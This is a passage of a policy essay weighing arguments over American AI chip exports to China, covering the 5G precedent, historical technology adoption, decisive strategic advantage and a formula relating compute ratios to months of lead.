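Even if the lock-in lasted, it would have to be worth the risk. Before Huang turned the narrow moment argument around, Patel asked him to suppose that Chinese companies used Nvidia's chips to find the flaws in American software first. Huang agreed that this would not be good, and said, "So let's not let it happen." He proposed to prevent it by keeping America ahead, with more and better chips. After Huang had turned the argument around, Patel asked how building the world's models on American hardware would stop a more capable China from launching cyberattacks. Huang replied, "There's no guarantee either way."

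The difficulty is that a new chip can help a Chinese lab as soon as the lab installs it, while the sales, technical standards and influence that come from lock-in take several years to build. Huang uses "critical" to mean the years when countries choose their hardware, and Patel used it to mean the years when AI becomes dangerous. The two periods may overlap, but if a country loses badly in Patel's sense, the hardware sales would do little to make up for it.

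The reversal does work in one situation. If rivals quickly match every new model but hardware choices last for decades, America would do better to secure the hardware market than to protect a capability lead of a few months. But anyone who believes this has abandoned most of the narrow-moment argument rather than turned it against its supporters.

Some people see a further benefit in dependence, because a China that relied on American chips would have something to lose in a crisis. Beijing can see this too, so it has a reason to limit its purchases while Washington might cut off the supply. That reason becomes stronger the more Washington talks about dependence.

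### The telecommunications precedent

Huang told Patel that policies like those Patel was defending had driven the American telecommunications industry out of "basically the world". He repeated the comparison to two House committees on 1 December 2026, saying that America must not "make the same mistake we made with 5G", the current generation of mobile networks. No large American company now makes complete mobile networks, and American carriers buy them mostly from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung.

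Export policy, however, does not explain the decline. Lucent, once the largest American maker of network equipment, had lent heavily to its own customers, and many of them failed or stopped buying when the telecoms bubble burst in 2000 and 2001. The French company Alcatel absorbed it in 2006. Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011. American carriers also used incompatible mobile standards, while Europe agreed on one, which gave Ericsson and Nokia a large common market. Western governments had relaxed their Cold War limits on selling telephone equipment to China by the mid-1990s. Washington's main restrictions on supplying Huawei date from 2019, after the American manufacturers were gone.

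Lucent and Motorola both did a lot of business in China during those years. Huawei grew alongside them, with help from its government, and later overtook them. If the precedent applies to selling chips at all, it suggests that access to the Chinese market does not stop a Chinese rival from succeeding. Huang would have a stronger argument if he used it only as a warning that a country that loses an industry may not get it back.

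### Why chips should count as much as models

Huang describes AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, the infrastructure that houses them, models and applications. He wants America to win in every layer, and asked Patel why one layer should lose an entire market so that another could benefit. This is a reasonable demand, because American policy shouldn't treat the interests of companies like Anthropic as the interests of the country, and Nvidia's profits pay for research that helps keep its chips ahead.

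ChinaTalk, however, went through the layers and concluded that only Nvidia and its competitor AMD gain commercially from selling AI chips to China. American developers of models and applications would face better-equipped Chinese competitors. Huang would reply that these American developers gain indirectly if the whole world uses American hardware, but that argument again depends on lock-in.

The immediate loss to Nvidia is also smaller than the size of the Chinese market suggests. Huang told Patel, "We have a shortage of GPUs", and said such bottlenecks last two or three years at most. While the shortage continues, Nvidia can sell most of the chips it keeps from China to other customers, although the H200, an older product, doesn't use quite the same factory capacity as the newest chips. H200 sales to customers based in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in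 the quarter ending 26 July 2026, according to EconoTimes. The serious commercial cost would come later, when supply has caught up and China's own industry has had years to grow. Huang's case about the chip industry is therefore mainly about the long run, and someone who thinks the next two or three years are decisive could accept nearly all of it and still refuse to sell until those years have passed.

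### What the American government said

President Trump gave mainly commercial reasons when he announced the H200 decision on social media in December 2025. He said the sales would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, because the government would take 25 per cent. He complained that the Biden administration had forced companies to spend billions of dollars on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. He treated national security as a limit on the sales, which were open only to approved customers and excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. According to Brookings, the terms capped sales to China at half of what American customers bought and required sellers to check their customers to keep the chips from military users.

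Officials also had a strategic reason, much the same as Huang's. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that American sales would take business from Huawei and weaken its incentive to catch up. In July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had defended sales of the weaker H20 chip by saying he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Neither relied on any view about a decisive period.

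A government that wanted to keep China dependent would sell it chips but not the machines for making them. That is roughly the administration's stated policy. According to ABC News, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead. But ChinaTalk complained in its notes on the interview that the administration had done almost nothing to close the gaps in those controls, even though Chinese factories could not produce their present "meager" output without foreign tools. If China can buy both the chips and the tools, it has little reason to stay dependent for long.

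### MacCarthy's conditional case

In a February 2026 commentary for Brookings, Mark MacCarthy says it may be right to sell because the next few years probably aren't critical. Huang reached a similar conclusion for almost the opposite reason, arguing that America should sell because those years are critical.

MacCarthy starts from the principle that a government should weigh the advantage an export control protects against the harm it does to other interests, including America's position in the world chip market. He then considers two possibilities. In the first, superintelligence is close, and developers can reach it only with chips that America alone can supply. Delaying China by a few years could then let American companies get there first and give their country a permanent advantage, so a blockade might make sense despite the harm. MacCarthy cites Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who wrote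 that in such a world America should tighten its controls "to the limits of enforceability".

If superintelligence is not close, the same blockade protects much less. Models from different companies become hard to tell apart, and customers choose on price and ease of use. DeepSeek and Alibaba have already built very capable models under the controls. America would be giving up the top end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese chips for a small and temporary advantage. MacCarthy favoured the looser policy because he believed that progress had levelled off.

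MacCarthy's argument is more careful than Huang's because he says what would make him wrong, but he overlooks AI systems that fall short of superintelligence and could still do harm. A system can be very good at finding software flaws without surpassing people at everything, and Patel's case for refusing chips requires only a system of that kind. So even without superintelligence, MacCarthy would have to weigh the harm from better-equipped Chinese hackers against the value of the chip market, which he doesn't do. If superintelligence is close, his argument doesn't support selling.

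## The case that no short period will decide the competition

MacCarthy would consider a blockade if he believed that superintelligence was close. Other critics doubt that the next few years will decide the competition even if AI improves very quickly, because countries take a long time to put a new technology to use, and rivals can copy it in the meantime. They disagree about chip sales, but none of them believes that the competition has a point at which one side wins for good.

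Jeffrey Ding makes the most direct attack. About two weeks after Anthropic published its two scenarios for 2028, he used his newsletter, ChinAI, to list seven assumptions in the paper that he considered unfounded. Ding, a former evangelical Christian, compares the company's confidence to religious dogma.

Ding starts with the limited window, noting that the expected date of transformative AI has slipped from 2026 or 2027, Amodei's estimate, to 2028. He jokes that it is always two years away. He also argues that we should look at when a country's companies and armed forces put AI to use, rather than when it arrives, because a country gains power from a technology by using it. He thinks this could take ten years or more with AI. In that case, export controls would do less good and their side effects would matter more.

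Anthropic thinks this delay will hardly exist. It wrote that a government with a new model that is better at, say, hacking or coordinating drone swarms could deploy it "in weeks, not years". Ding checked the citation and found a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He replied that people have exaggerated how much AI the drones in that war use.

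He also rejects Anthropic's belief that China would adopt AI more effectively than the United States if their models were about equal, and he objects that Anthropic considers only two futures. He supports his objections about adoption mainly with his own research.

### How long adoption took in the past

Economists call electricity, the steam engine and the computer general-purpose technologies. These technologies keep improving, are used in most of the economy, and bring their full benefits only after people have invented other things to go with them and reorganised their work.

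Ding's book explains how technology changes the ranking of great powers by looking at how widely each country used the big inventions, according to *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), a notice from the Elliott School at his university. Most theories look at which country made them. Ding compares the two explanations in three industrial revolutions. In the second, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. He attributes this to America's wider use of machine tools and its large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the third, from about 1960 to 2000, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips but never overtook the United States, where businesses made more use of computers.

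These three cases count against the idea that the country with the best invention automatically wins. But three cases can't prove a general law, and a productive economy may adopt technology faster because it is already productive.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021), the study closest to the dispute over AI, traces how armed forces adopted electricity. Civilian industry had been slow to adopt it. Usable dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power installed in American factories. Their share was 55 per cent in 1919, and the large gains in productivity came only in the 1920s. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little, and most of the savings came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

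Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy had wireless telegraphy in 1900 and a patchy worldwide network by 1914. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

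To find out who gained most, Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia. The Russian military had some early successes with electricity, making good electric mines and jamming Japanese radio in 1904. But it lost badly at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and the Germans had access to detailed Russian marching orders. Ding and Dafoe blame Russia's weak civilian electrical industry, which had too few skilled people and relied on foreign parts.

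Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the whole difference. So Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which appeared at about the same time but required a much narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to keeping up in submarines, and its best ones were as good as foreign ones. This makes general backwardness a less likely explanation, although Russia's submarines also suffered from its dependence on German engines.

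If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe caution that one case is limited evidence, that AI differs from electricity in important ways, and that the delay before new technologies bring benefits may be getting shorter.

Even if the timetable is right, it applies to the transformation of a whole military, and a single application can matter much sooner. The US Navy introduced what historians generally consider the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them. In 1917, when most armies had barely begun to electrify, British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, which helped bring the United States into the war. A model that finds software flaws seems more like these single applications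 than like the electrification of a whole army, so Ding's history does little to weaken Patel's worry about hacking.

The history also gives some support to export controls. Ding and Dafoe argue that laggards don't inevitably catch up, unlike other scholars who had suggested that general-purpose technologies spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe report that when war cut off Russia's imports of electrical equipment, its own industry could not replace them. That is a precedent for denying a rival components over a long period, but not much of one for a lead of a few months, because the British advantage came from a broad industry and many engineers, which took decades to build.

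### Is China good at adoption?

In Anthropic's bad scenario, China's models are slightly worse than America's but China gets more out of them. Ding thinks the opposite is more likely. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argued that assessments of China rely too heavily on its ability to produce new technology, which analysts usually measure by patents, scientific papers and research spending. He found that China did much worse on how widely its businesses use digital technology. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), a summary for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he compared China to the Soviet Union in the 1960s and wrote that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. In ChinAI he added that they use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having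 giant domestic suppliers such as Alibaba.

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in both countries, also rejects the idea of a decisive period, but he disagrees with Ding about China's deployment of AI. He says that while American companies chase superintelligence, Chinese ones are deploying "good enough" AI on a huge scale. His examples include ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has passed 100 million daily users, and China's 54 per cent share of the world's industrial robot installations.

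A country of 1.4 billion people can have the most users of a technology even if many of its businesses hardly use it. But China produces only about 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods, so its share of robot installations is high even for the size of its manufacturing sector. Ding's finding looks out of date, at least for robots. His evidence on cloud computing is more relevant to AI, since most companies use large models through the cloud.

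If Ding is right, Chinese models could match American ones without giving China the advantage that Anthropic fears. If Graylin is right, that fear is reasonable, but a lead in models would do little to address it unless American organisations also learn to use the models they have.

Graylin thinks the American military is particularly slow. Approving a model for classified work can take more than 12 months, and he cites reports that officers planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. He says Chinese agencies have far fewer delays. The American delays are good evidence against "weeks, not years", at least in Washington. But someone who wants to deny China chips could take them as a reason to seek a longer lead, because a year-long approval would outlast a lead of a few months.

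### Decisive strategic advantage

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes a letter in which Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, gives Bostrom's definition as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Wang says a superintelligence might provide this advantage by crippling an enemy's command systems, or by improving itself so fast that nobody could catch up with its owner's science.

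For Bostrom, much depended on how fast AI improves compared with how far the leader is ahead of its nearest rival. Suppose that capability, measured on some scale, doubles every year. A developer six months ahead then has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, a six-month lead makes the system 64 times as capable. So people who agree about the length of the lead can reasonably disagree about whether it is decisive.

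Bostrom was writing about any project that might pull ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out that he did not present the idea as competition between great powers. That framing came later. According to Transformer, policy circles in Washington took up the idea after the release of ChatGPT, along with two others: that very capable AI was imminent and that it would arrive suddenly. The three belong together because, as the calculation above shows, a lead of months would not be decisive without a sudden arrival.

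Graylin argues that this picture of AI is wrong. He expects an evolving collection of systems that competitors will copy, with no single point at which one becomes all-powerful. He also thinks software is almost impossible to secure. As evidence, he cites reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and tests in which GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model on general release, matched its hacking ability. The release of GPT-5.5 shows that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was short, but because both companies are American, it is little evidence of how soon a Chinese lab could build such a model. A Chinese hacker might, however, be able to use GPT-5.5.

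He is more persuasive about what a country would have to do to use a brief lead. He says its advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless it was willing to launch an all-out attack on China with an untested system, and that even a successful attack would bring devastating retaliation. This makes Bauschard's question about how a small lead becomes military domination more pressing, because one possible answer is a war that few supporters of the idea would want to start.

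The belief that a short period will decide the competition is dangerous even if it is wrong, because a government may act on it. A policy of winning within that period gives the other side a reason to act before it ends. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage, it might attack data centres or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips.

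Graylin suggests viewing the competition partly as a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. He describes America as hunting the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares, which are useful applications. The comparison fails because America may not need China's help to build superintelligence. It fits better if the stag is superintelligence that is safe for everyone, but then it supports cooperation on safety and doesn't show that one country couldn't build such a system alone.

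#### The four-year nuclear monopoly

Graylin disputes the idea of a permanent lead by pointing out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949 with help from spies in the American programme. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly did not let America dictate terms, even though it lasted at least twice as long as the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for.

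But the atomic bomb helped end a world war while only the United States had it. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang's letter in a piece for the Lowy Institute, points out that the war would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. He is less sure that coming second mattered much in the Cold War. He thinks the value of being first in AI depends on whether the United States and China are already in an existential struggle and whether AI will be an even greater weapon than the bomb.

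Four years also understates the American advantage. One successful test did not give the Soviet Union an arsenal, and in 1962 the United States still had several times as many warheads. China would be in a similar position in AI if it matched the best American model but lacked the chips to run many copies of its own.

The bomb differs from AI in ways that help each side of the argument. AI may help to design better AI, which a bomb could not do for bombs, so a lead in AI could grow while it lasted. But the lead may also be easier to lose, because a thief can copy a finished model's weights onto a few disks, whereas making a bomb required enormous plants to produce uranium or plutonium. The nuclear comparison is good evidence that a technological monopoly need not last, but much weaker evidence that nothing important can happen before it ends.

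### Several competitions at once

Ding objects to Anthropic's two futures partly because he finds them too tidy. He doubts that separate American and Chinese systems exist, since the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He also quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who think exported Chinese networks won't make other countries authoritarian, just as the internet didn't make China free. Anthropic called its scenarios hypothetical, so it wasn't claiming that nothing else could happen. But its paper recommends policies by comparing only those two outcomes, and if a third is likelier, it might call for different policies.

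In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, describes separate competitions over the best models, computing infrastructure, the technologies and standards that other countries use, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. An edge in one does not automatically bring an edge in the others. He thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, with America ahead in advanced AI services and China ahead in cheap models and physical machines. Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy.

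Kahl does not conclude that America should sell China more chips. He regards compute as America's most significant advantage, with American companies controlling about 70 per cent of the world's total and Chinese ones about 10 per cent. He warns that selling the H200 could help Chinese companies spread their cheaper technology abroad and build AI into machines and factories. Graylin, who wants narrower controls, concedes that some controls might gain time in a direct conflict. So a person can reject the idea that a short period will decide the competition and still want to keep chips from China to preserve a long-term advantage.

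Kahl's competitions may not stay separate. Anthropic expects the best models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and a model that was good enough at engineering could also help its owner catch up in robotics. At present, a better language model doesn't give a country better factories. Whether that changes depends on how much of the work AI can do by itself, and Ding's argument from history depends on the same thing.

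### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

A reader who admired Ding's book complained in a comment on the newsletter that Ding had not taken seriously the possibility of massive improvement in a short time. The criticism is fair, because Ding gives recursive self-improvement only one paragraph.

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. Electricity needed power stations, cables and rebuilt factories, while a new model reaches its users over an internet connection they already have. More importantly, electrification was slow because people had to learn new skills and redesign their work, and a dynamo could not help with either. An AI system that can do skilled work might write the software that connects it to a company's records, or teach the staff to use it. Anthropic reports that after Firefox's developers got access to Mythos Preview, they fixed more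 security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025, although this was about the easiest case possible, because they were experts who already had a routine for fixing bugs.

Adoption is also easy in AI research, because recursive self-improvement requires only a few developers to adopt the models, and they build the models themselves and want to use them at once. A lead could therefore grow quickly inside the laboratories while hospitals, factories and armies were still changing slowly. Ding's historical work offers little evidence on this, because it deals with how a technology spreads through a whole economy or military.

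Ding draws his answer from OpenAI's account of "harness engineering", an experiment in which three engineers built a software product with AI agents writing all the code. The engineers' main job became designing the agents' environment, specifying their incentives and building feedback loops to monitor them. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Ding argues that if three specialists at a leading AI company had to make these adjustments, a whole economy or military will need a great deal of time to adapt.

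The example supports Ding less than he thinks. The team built the product, and by OpenAI's account the Friday cleaning ended when the engineers wrote down their standards and gave that job to agents too. Reorganisation was necessary, as he says, but AI then took over part of it. An army could not copy this as easily, because a bad order is harder to undo than bad code and because officers, like the captains who resisted radio, may not want to give up authority.

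The two views differ on what will happen to the delay between a model's release and its routine use. If organisations determine how fast AI is adopted, the delay should remain at several years in most of them however good the models become. If AI can do much of the work of adoption, the delay should shrink with each generation of models, in ministries and hospitals as well as in software companies. Output per worker and the age of the models that armed forces rely on would be better measures than the number of users, since factories bought many electric motors before they gained much from them. Ding's history will look like a good guide if American officers in 2028 are still planning operations with a model that is 20 months old, but Anthropic's "weeks, not years" will look much more reasonable if they are using one released the month before.

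## What "any compute at all" claims, and what "more compute helps" claims

However quickly countries adopt AI, a shipment of chips changes the competition only through the models it helps a country build and the number of copies it lets the country run. People arguing about sales often debate whether China already has "enough" compute instead of how large these effects are. That debate assumes there is a threshold, which Patel said he was not claiming.

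### What would refute each claim

The claim that any compute at all means losing everything is false, because China already has compute and the loss hasn't happened. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, a chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. That estimate could be several times too high, and China would still have far more than zero. A defender might answer that the loss is certain but hasn't happened yet, but then refusing China more chips would be pointless, because China would already have all it needs to win.

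A threshold above China's present stock, such as Amodei's figure of millions of chips, is a more serious possibility. To test such a claim, we need to know how many chips it takes to reach the threshold, what happens then, and who has to hold them. ChinaTalk estimates that China already has millions of chips, but they are divided among many companies, and Amodei was describing what it takes to build one extremely capable system. A developer that built such a system with far fewer chips would be evidence against his threshold, as would one that had millions and still couldn't build it.

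The claim that more compute helps would be false if larger training runs had stopped producing better models or if Chinese companies had no way to use more chips. The size of China's stock is not evidence against this claim, because a country with 2.8 million chips can still do more with 3 million.

There is some direct evidence that more compute helps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, it looked at three families of Llama models, because Meta trained each family by the same method at different sizes. Capability rose roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling added about the same amount. On average, a doubling was worth about two and a half months of progress by the world's best models. That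 average comes from only 12 models, none of them recent, and the effect varied a good deal between families.

A logarithm also means that the same number of chips adds less and less as the stock grows. "Any marginal compute is helpful" is true even of a single chip, but that is no basis for a policy. Huang came close to this objection when he told Patel that the same logic would apply to microprocessors, memory chips or electricity. Patel answered that America does control the technology for making the most advanced memory. Huang said that American companies sell China plenty of ordinary memory and processors, and that they are right to. He has a good point, because almost anything useful helps a rival a little, so the marginal claim can't justify a ban without an estimate of how much the extra compute would help.

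### Huang's own threshold

Patel had argued that American labs reached the hacking ability of Mythos Preview first because they had more compute. Huang replied that for this to be true, "you have to take it to the extremes ..." This doesn't follow. Suppose an American lab can train a model in 100 days. A Chinese lab with a tenth as many chips would need 1,000 days, or 500 if it bought enough American chips to double its stock. The American lab finishes first in both cases, but the extra chips still bring the Chinese model forward by well over a year.

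Huang's claim that China already has enough compute implies a threshold, but he never said what it was. To defeat Patel's argument, the claim has to mean that compute above the threshold makes little difference to when China gets such a model or how widely China uses it. It isn't enough that China can train one, because Patel had already agreed that it eventually could. Huang offered no argument for the stronger claim, and some of his other remarks count against it. He dismissed a world in which only America had any compute as unrealistic, but did not deny that America would be further ahead in it. He also told Patel that America "should always have more", which makes little sense if both countries are past the point where more compute matters.

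Later tests give his claim mixed support. In July 2026, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, British and American government institutes assessed Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). One of the institutes' tests measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. A Chinese model may have done better at finding flaws, which is a different skill. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, quotes researchers who thought Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was level with Mythos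 in some bug-finding.

This doesn't refute Huang, because Moonshot may have lacked know-how rather than chips. But a country can have enough compute to build a model long before it builds one, and Patel was arguing about the time in between.

### A thousand copies or a million

Arithmetic supports Patel's point about the difference between a million AI hackers and a thousand. Suppose a government wants to search a million programs for flaws, and one copy of its model takes a day to search one program. A million copies would finish in a day, while a thousand would take almost three years. A thousand copies would search 3 per cent of the programs in the month that Anthropic's partners had for repairs.

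The number of copies of a model that can run rises in direct proportion to the chips available, not logarithmically. Doubling a lab's inference compute gives it twice as many AI hackers, while the same increase in training compute gives it a model that is a few months better. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes America's larger stock of compute as "10x More AI Workers" and criticises the usual focus on whether Chinese models are as good. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment and points out that controls can restrict a whole AI industry more easily than one training run. An excellent Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed, since a lab can train one with a small share of the country's chips.

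The comparison between a million copies and a thousand exaggerates in one respect, because many copies will find the same flaws and an attacker who wants to shut down one power grid needs only one way in. A thousand copies may well be enough for that, so Huang's talk of a threshold is reasonable for a single important target. The larger number matters when an attacker has many targets, or when a defender wants to find every flaw before someone else does. ChinaTalk is probably right that armed forces never run out of uses for compute, but the first few uses may be the most dangerous.

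### Turning a compute advantage into months

A simple formula shows roughly how much a sale might shorten the American lead. Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, and that both countries' effective compute grows by the same factor, g, every year. Let R be the ratio of America's effective compute to China's. China reaches America's present level once it has multiplied its own effective compute by R. In t years it multiplies it by g to the power t, so the lead in years is:

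lead = ln(R) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If R is 10, training compute grows about fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then g is 12 and the lead is 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If American chip sales double China's effective compute, R falls to 5 and the lead falls to about 8 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1-fold for the annual growth in training compute.

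More recent figures suggest that g could be higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute at about fivefold a year and the improvement in algorithms at two to six times, which makes g between 10 and 30. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research group updated in November, also estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year. But the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The leading labs' training compute has grown faster partly because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI expects that to become harder within a few years. If training compute slowed to 2.5-fold growth and algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year, g would be 5.

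| Yearly growth in effective compute (g) | Lead when R is 10 | Lead after China's compute doubles | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2 months | 12.0 months | 5.2 |
| 10 | 12.0 months | 8.4 months | 3.6 |
| 12 | 11.1 months | 7.8 months | 3.3 |
| 30 | 8.1 months | 5.7 months | 2.4 |

Doubling China's compute shortens America's lead by ln(2)/ln(g) years, which does not depend on R. With g at 12, that is a little over three months, whether America began with a hundred times China's compute or four times. This is Patel's claim in mathematical form, and it does not single out any level of compute as special. The marginal effect can also be small, since adding 1 per cent to China's compute shortens the lead by a day and a half.

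If AI progress becomes explosive, as some people expect, the formula implies that the lead in time will shrink unless R grows too. If AI research raised g to 1,000, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of only four months, although America's models would be as far ahead in effective compute as before. So America would need the compounding advantage that Anthropic describes, rather than a constant one, to keep its lead through such a period.

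With g at 12, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants requires a ratio of between 12 and 144. With g at 30, a 24-month lead requires a ratio of 900. Refusing chips is unlikely to produce such ratios alone, so the longer lead depends heavily on Anthropic's other proposals, such as stopping distillation. The same arithmetic applies to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which describes a Chinese plan to smuggle chips and copy American advances to stay one or two years behind rather than four or five. With g at 12, a four-year gap means a ratio of more than 20,000, which would have to come mostly from China losing access to American ideas.

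### If the lead is only seven months

Suppose tests of the two countries' models show a lead of seven months. With g at 12, the formula implies that R is about 4.3. If America really has ten times as much compute, the difference between 4.3 and 10 needs an explanation.

A g of 12 may be too low. A tenfold advantage produces a seven-month lead if g is about 52. That is well above the usual estimates, but in one calculation by Ho and colleagues, algorithms improve about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Combined with fivefold growth in compute, ninefold improvement makes the lead just over seven months, which leaves no discrepancy to explain.

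Distillation could also explain it. If distillation let a Chinese lab reach the same capability with 1/2.3 of the compute, a compute ratio of 10 would have the effect of a ratio of 4.3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it, but calls the evidence patchy. Its example is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was only part of the method. Distilled models may also do better on standard tests than in ordinary use, in which case the true lead is longer than seven months.

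A follower can also save compute by copying ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024 went on the runs that produced its released models. Much of the rest went on experiments, and a lab that already knows which experiments worked can skip many of them. If Chinese labs do this, we would expect them to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does, at about 23 per cent, but Zhipu's share is about 12 per cent, close to OpenAI's.

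Finally, the compute ratio between countries can differ from the ratio between their labs, which is why the AI Futures Project expects only a short American lead. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because some gaps between labs are just as wide. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

These explanations have different implications for chip sales. If distillation simply makes each Chinese chip go 2.3 times as far, America still loses the same three months or so when the number of chips doubles. If Chinese labs mostly wait for American ideas and copy them, their own compute matters less, so selling them chips matters less too.

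### Where the formula breaks down

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and mostly copies, with 81 per cent of its initial progress coming from knowledge that spreads from the leader. The pace of the leader's own research rises with the square root of its compute. If the same holds for the follower, doubling its compute makes its own research 41 per cent faster but its total progress only about 8 per cent faster at first. More compute still helps in this model, but much less than in the formula.

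Compute matters far more in Gan's model if the leader stops. The follower then needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original six-month lag, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. So a country that wants to use its lead to pause for safety should worry about its rival's chips even if that rival has relied on copying ideas. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12 months from an AI Futures Project scenario, so they illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates for China.

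The formula also assumes that a better algorithm helps both sides equally. Gundlach and colleagues found reason to doubt this by comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If other advances work the same way, a developer with more chips gains more from the same algorithm, and America's advantage in effective compute is larger than its advantage in chips. That would weaken Huang's argument that good algorithms make up for a shortage of chips. However, the experiments used very small models, and other improvements the researchers tested helped about equally at every size.

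Unequal growth would change the lead over time. If America's effective compute grew twelvefold a year and China's eightfold, the lead would lengthen by about two months every year.

A larger difficulty is that R can refer to the chips that train a model or to all the chips a country has. In his own ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimates that about 128,000 of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents make up a dedicated training cluster. If America sold China 100,000 H200s, each with roughly the raw computing power of an H100, and they all went into that cluster, they would increase it by 78 per cent and shorten the lead by almost three months (with g at 12). If Chinese companies instead spread them evenly across everything they do, the chips would shorten the lead by five days.

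A single sale also has less effect as the rival's other compute grows. If the rest of the training cluster quadrupled within a year, those 100,000 chips would then shorten the lead by less than a month. This partly supports the narrow-moment argument, because chips sold just before a decisive period would do more harm than the same chips sold several years earlier.

Some work does have a minimum scale. A very large training run needs many chips that exchange data quickly, and RAND suggests that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, with more energy and harder engineering. Success at a particular task can also arrive suddenly. In the model that Ho and colleagues fitted to their data, test scores follow an S-shaped curve, staying near zero while the test is much too hard, reaching 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty, and then levelling off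 near 100. Compute could therefore grow smoothly while a model went from hopeless to dangerous at hacking within a year or so. Such a threshold is consistent with the marginal claim, because extra compute lets a country cross it sooner, but a threshold for one task is no reason to think that the whole competition is decided on the same date.

### Chips and enriched uranium

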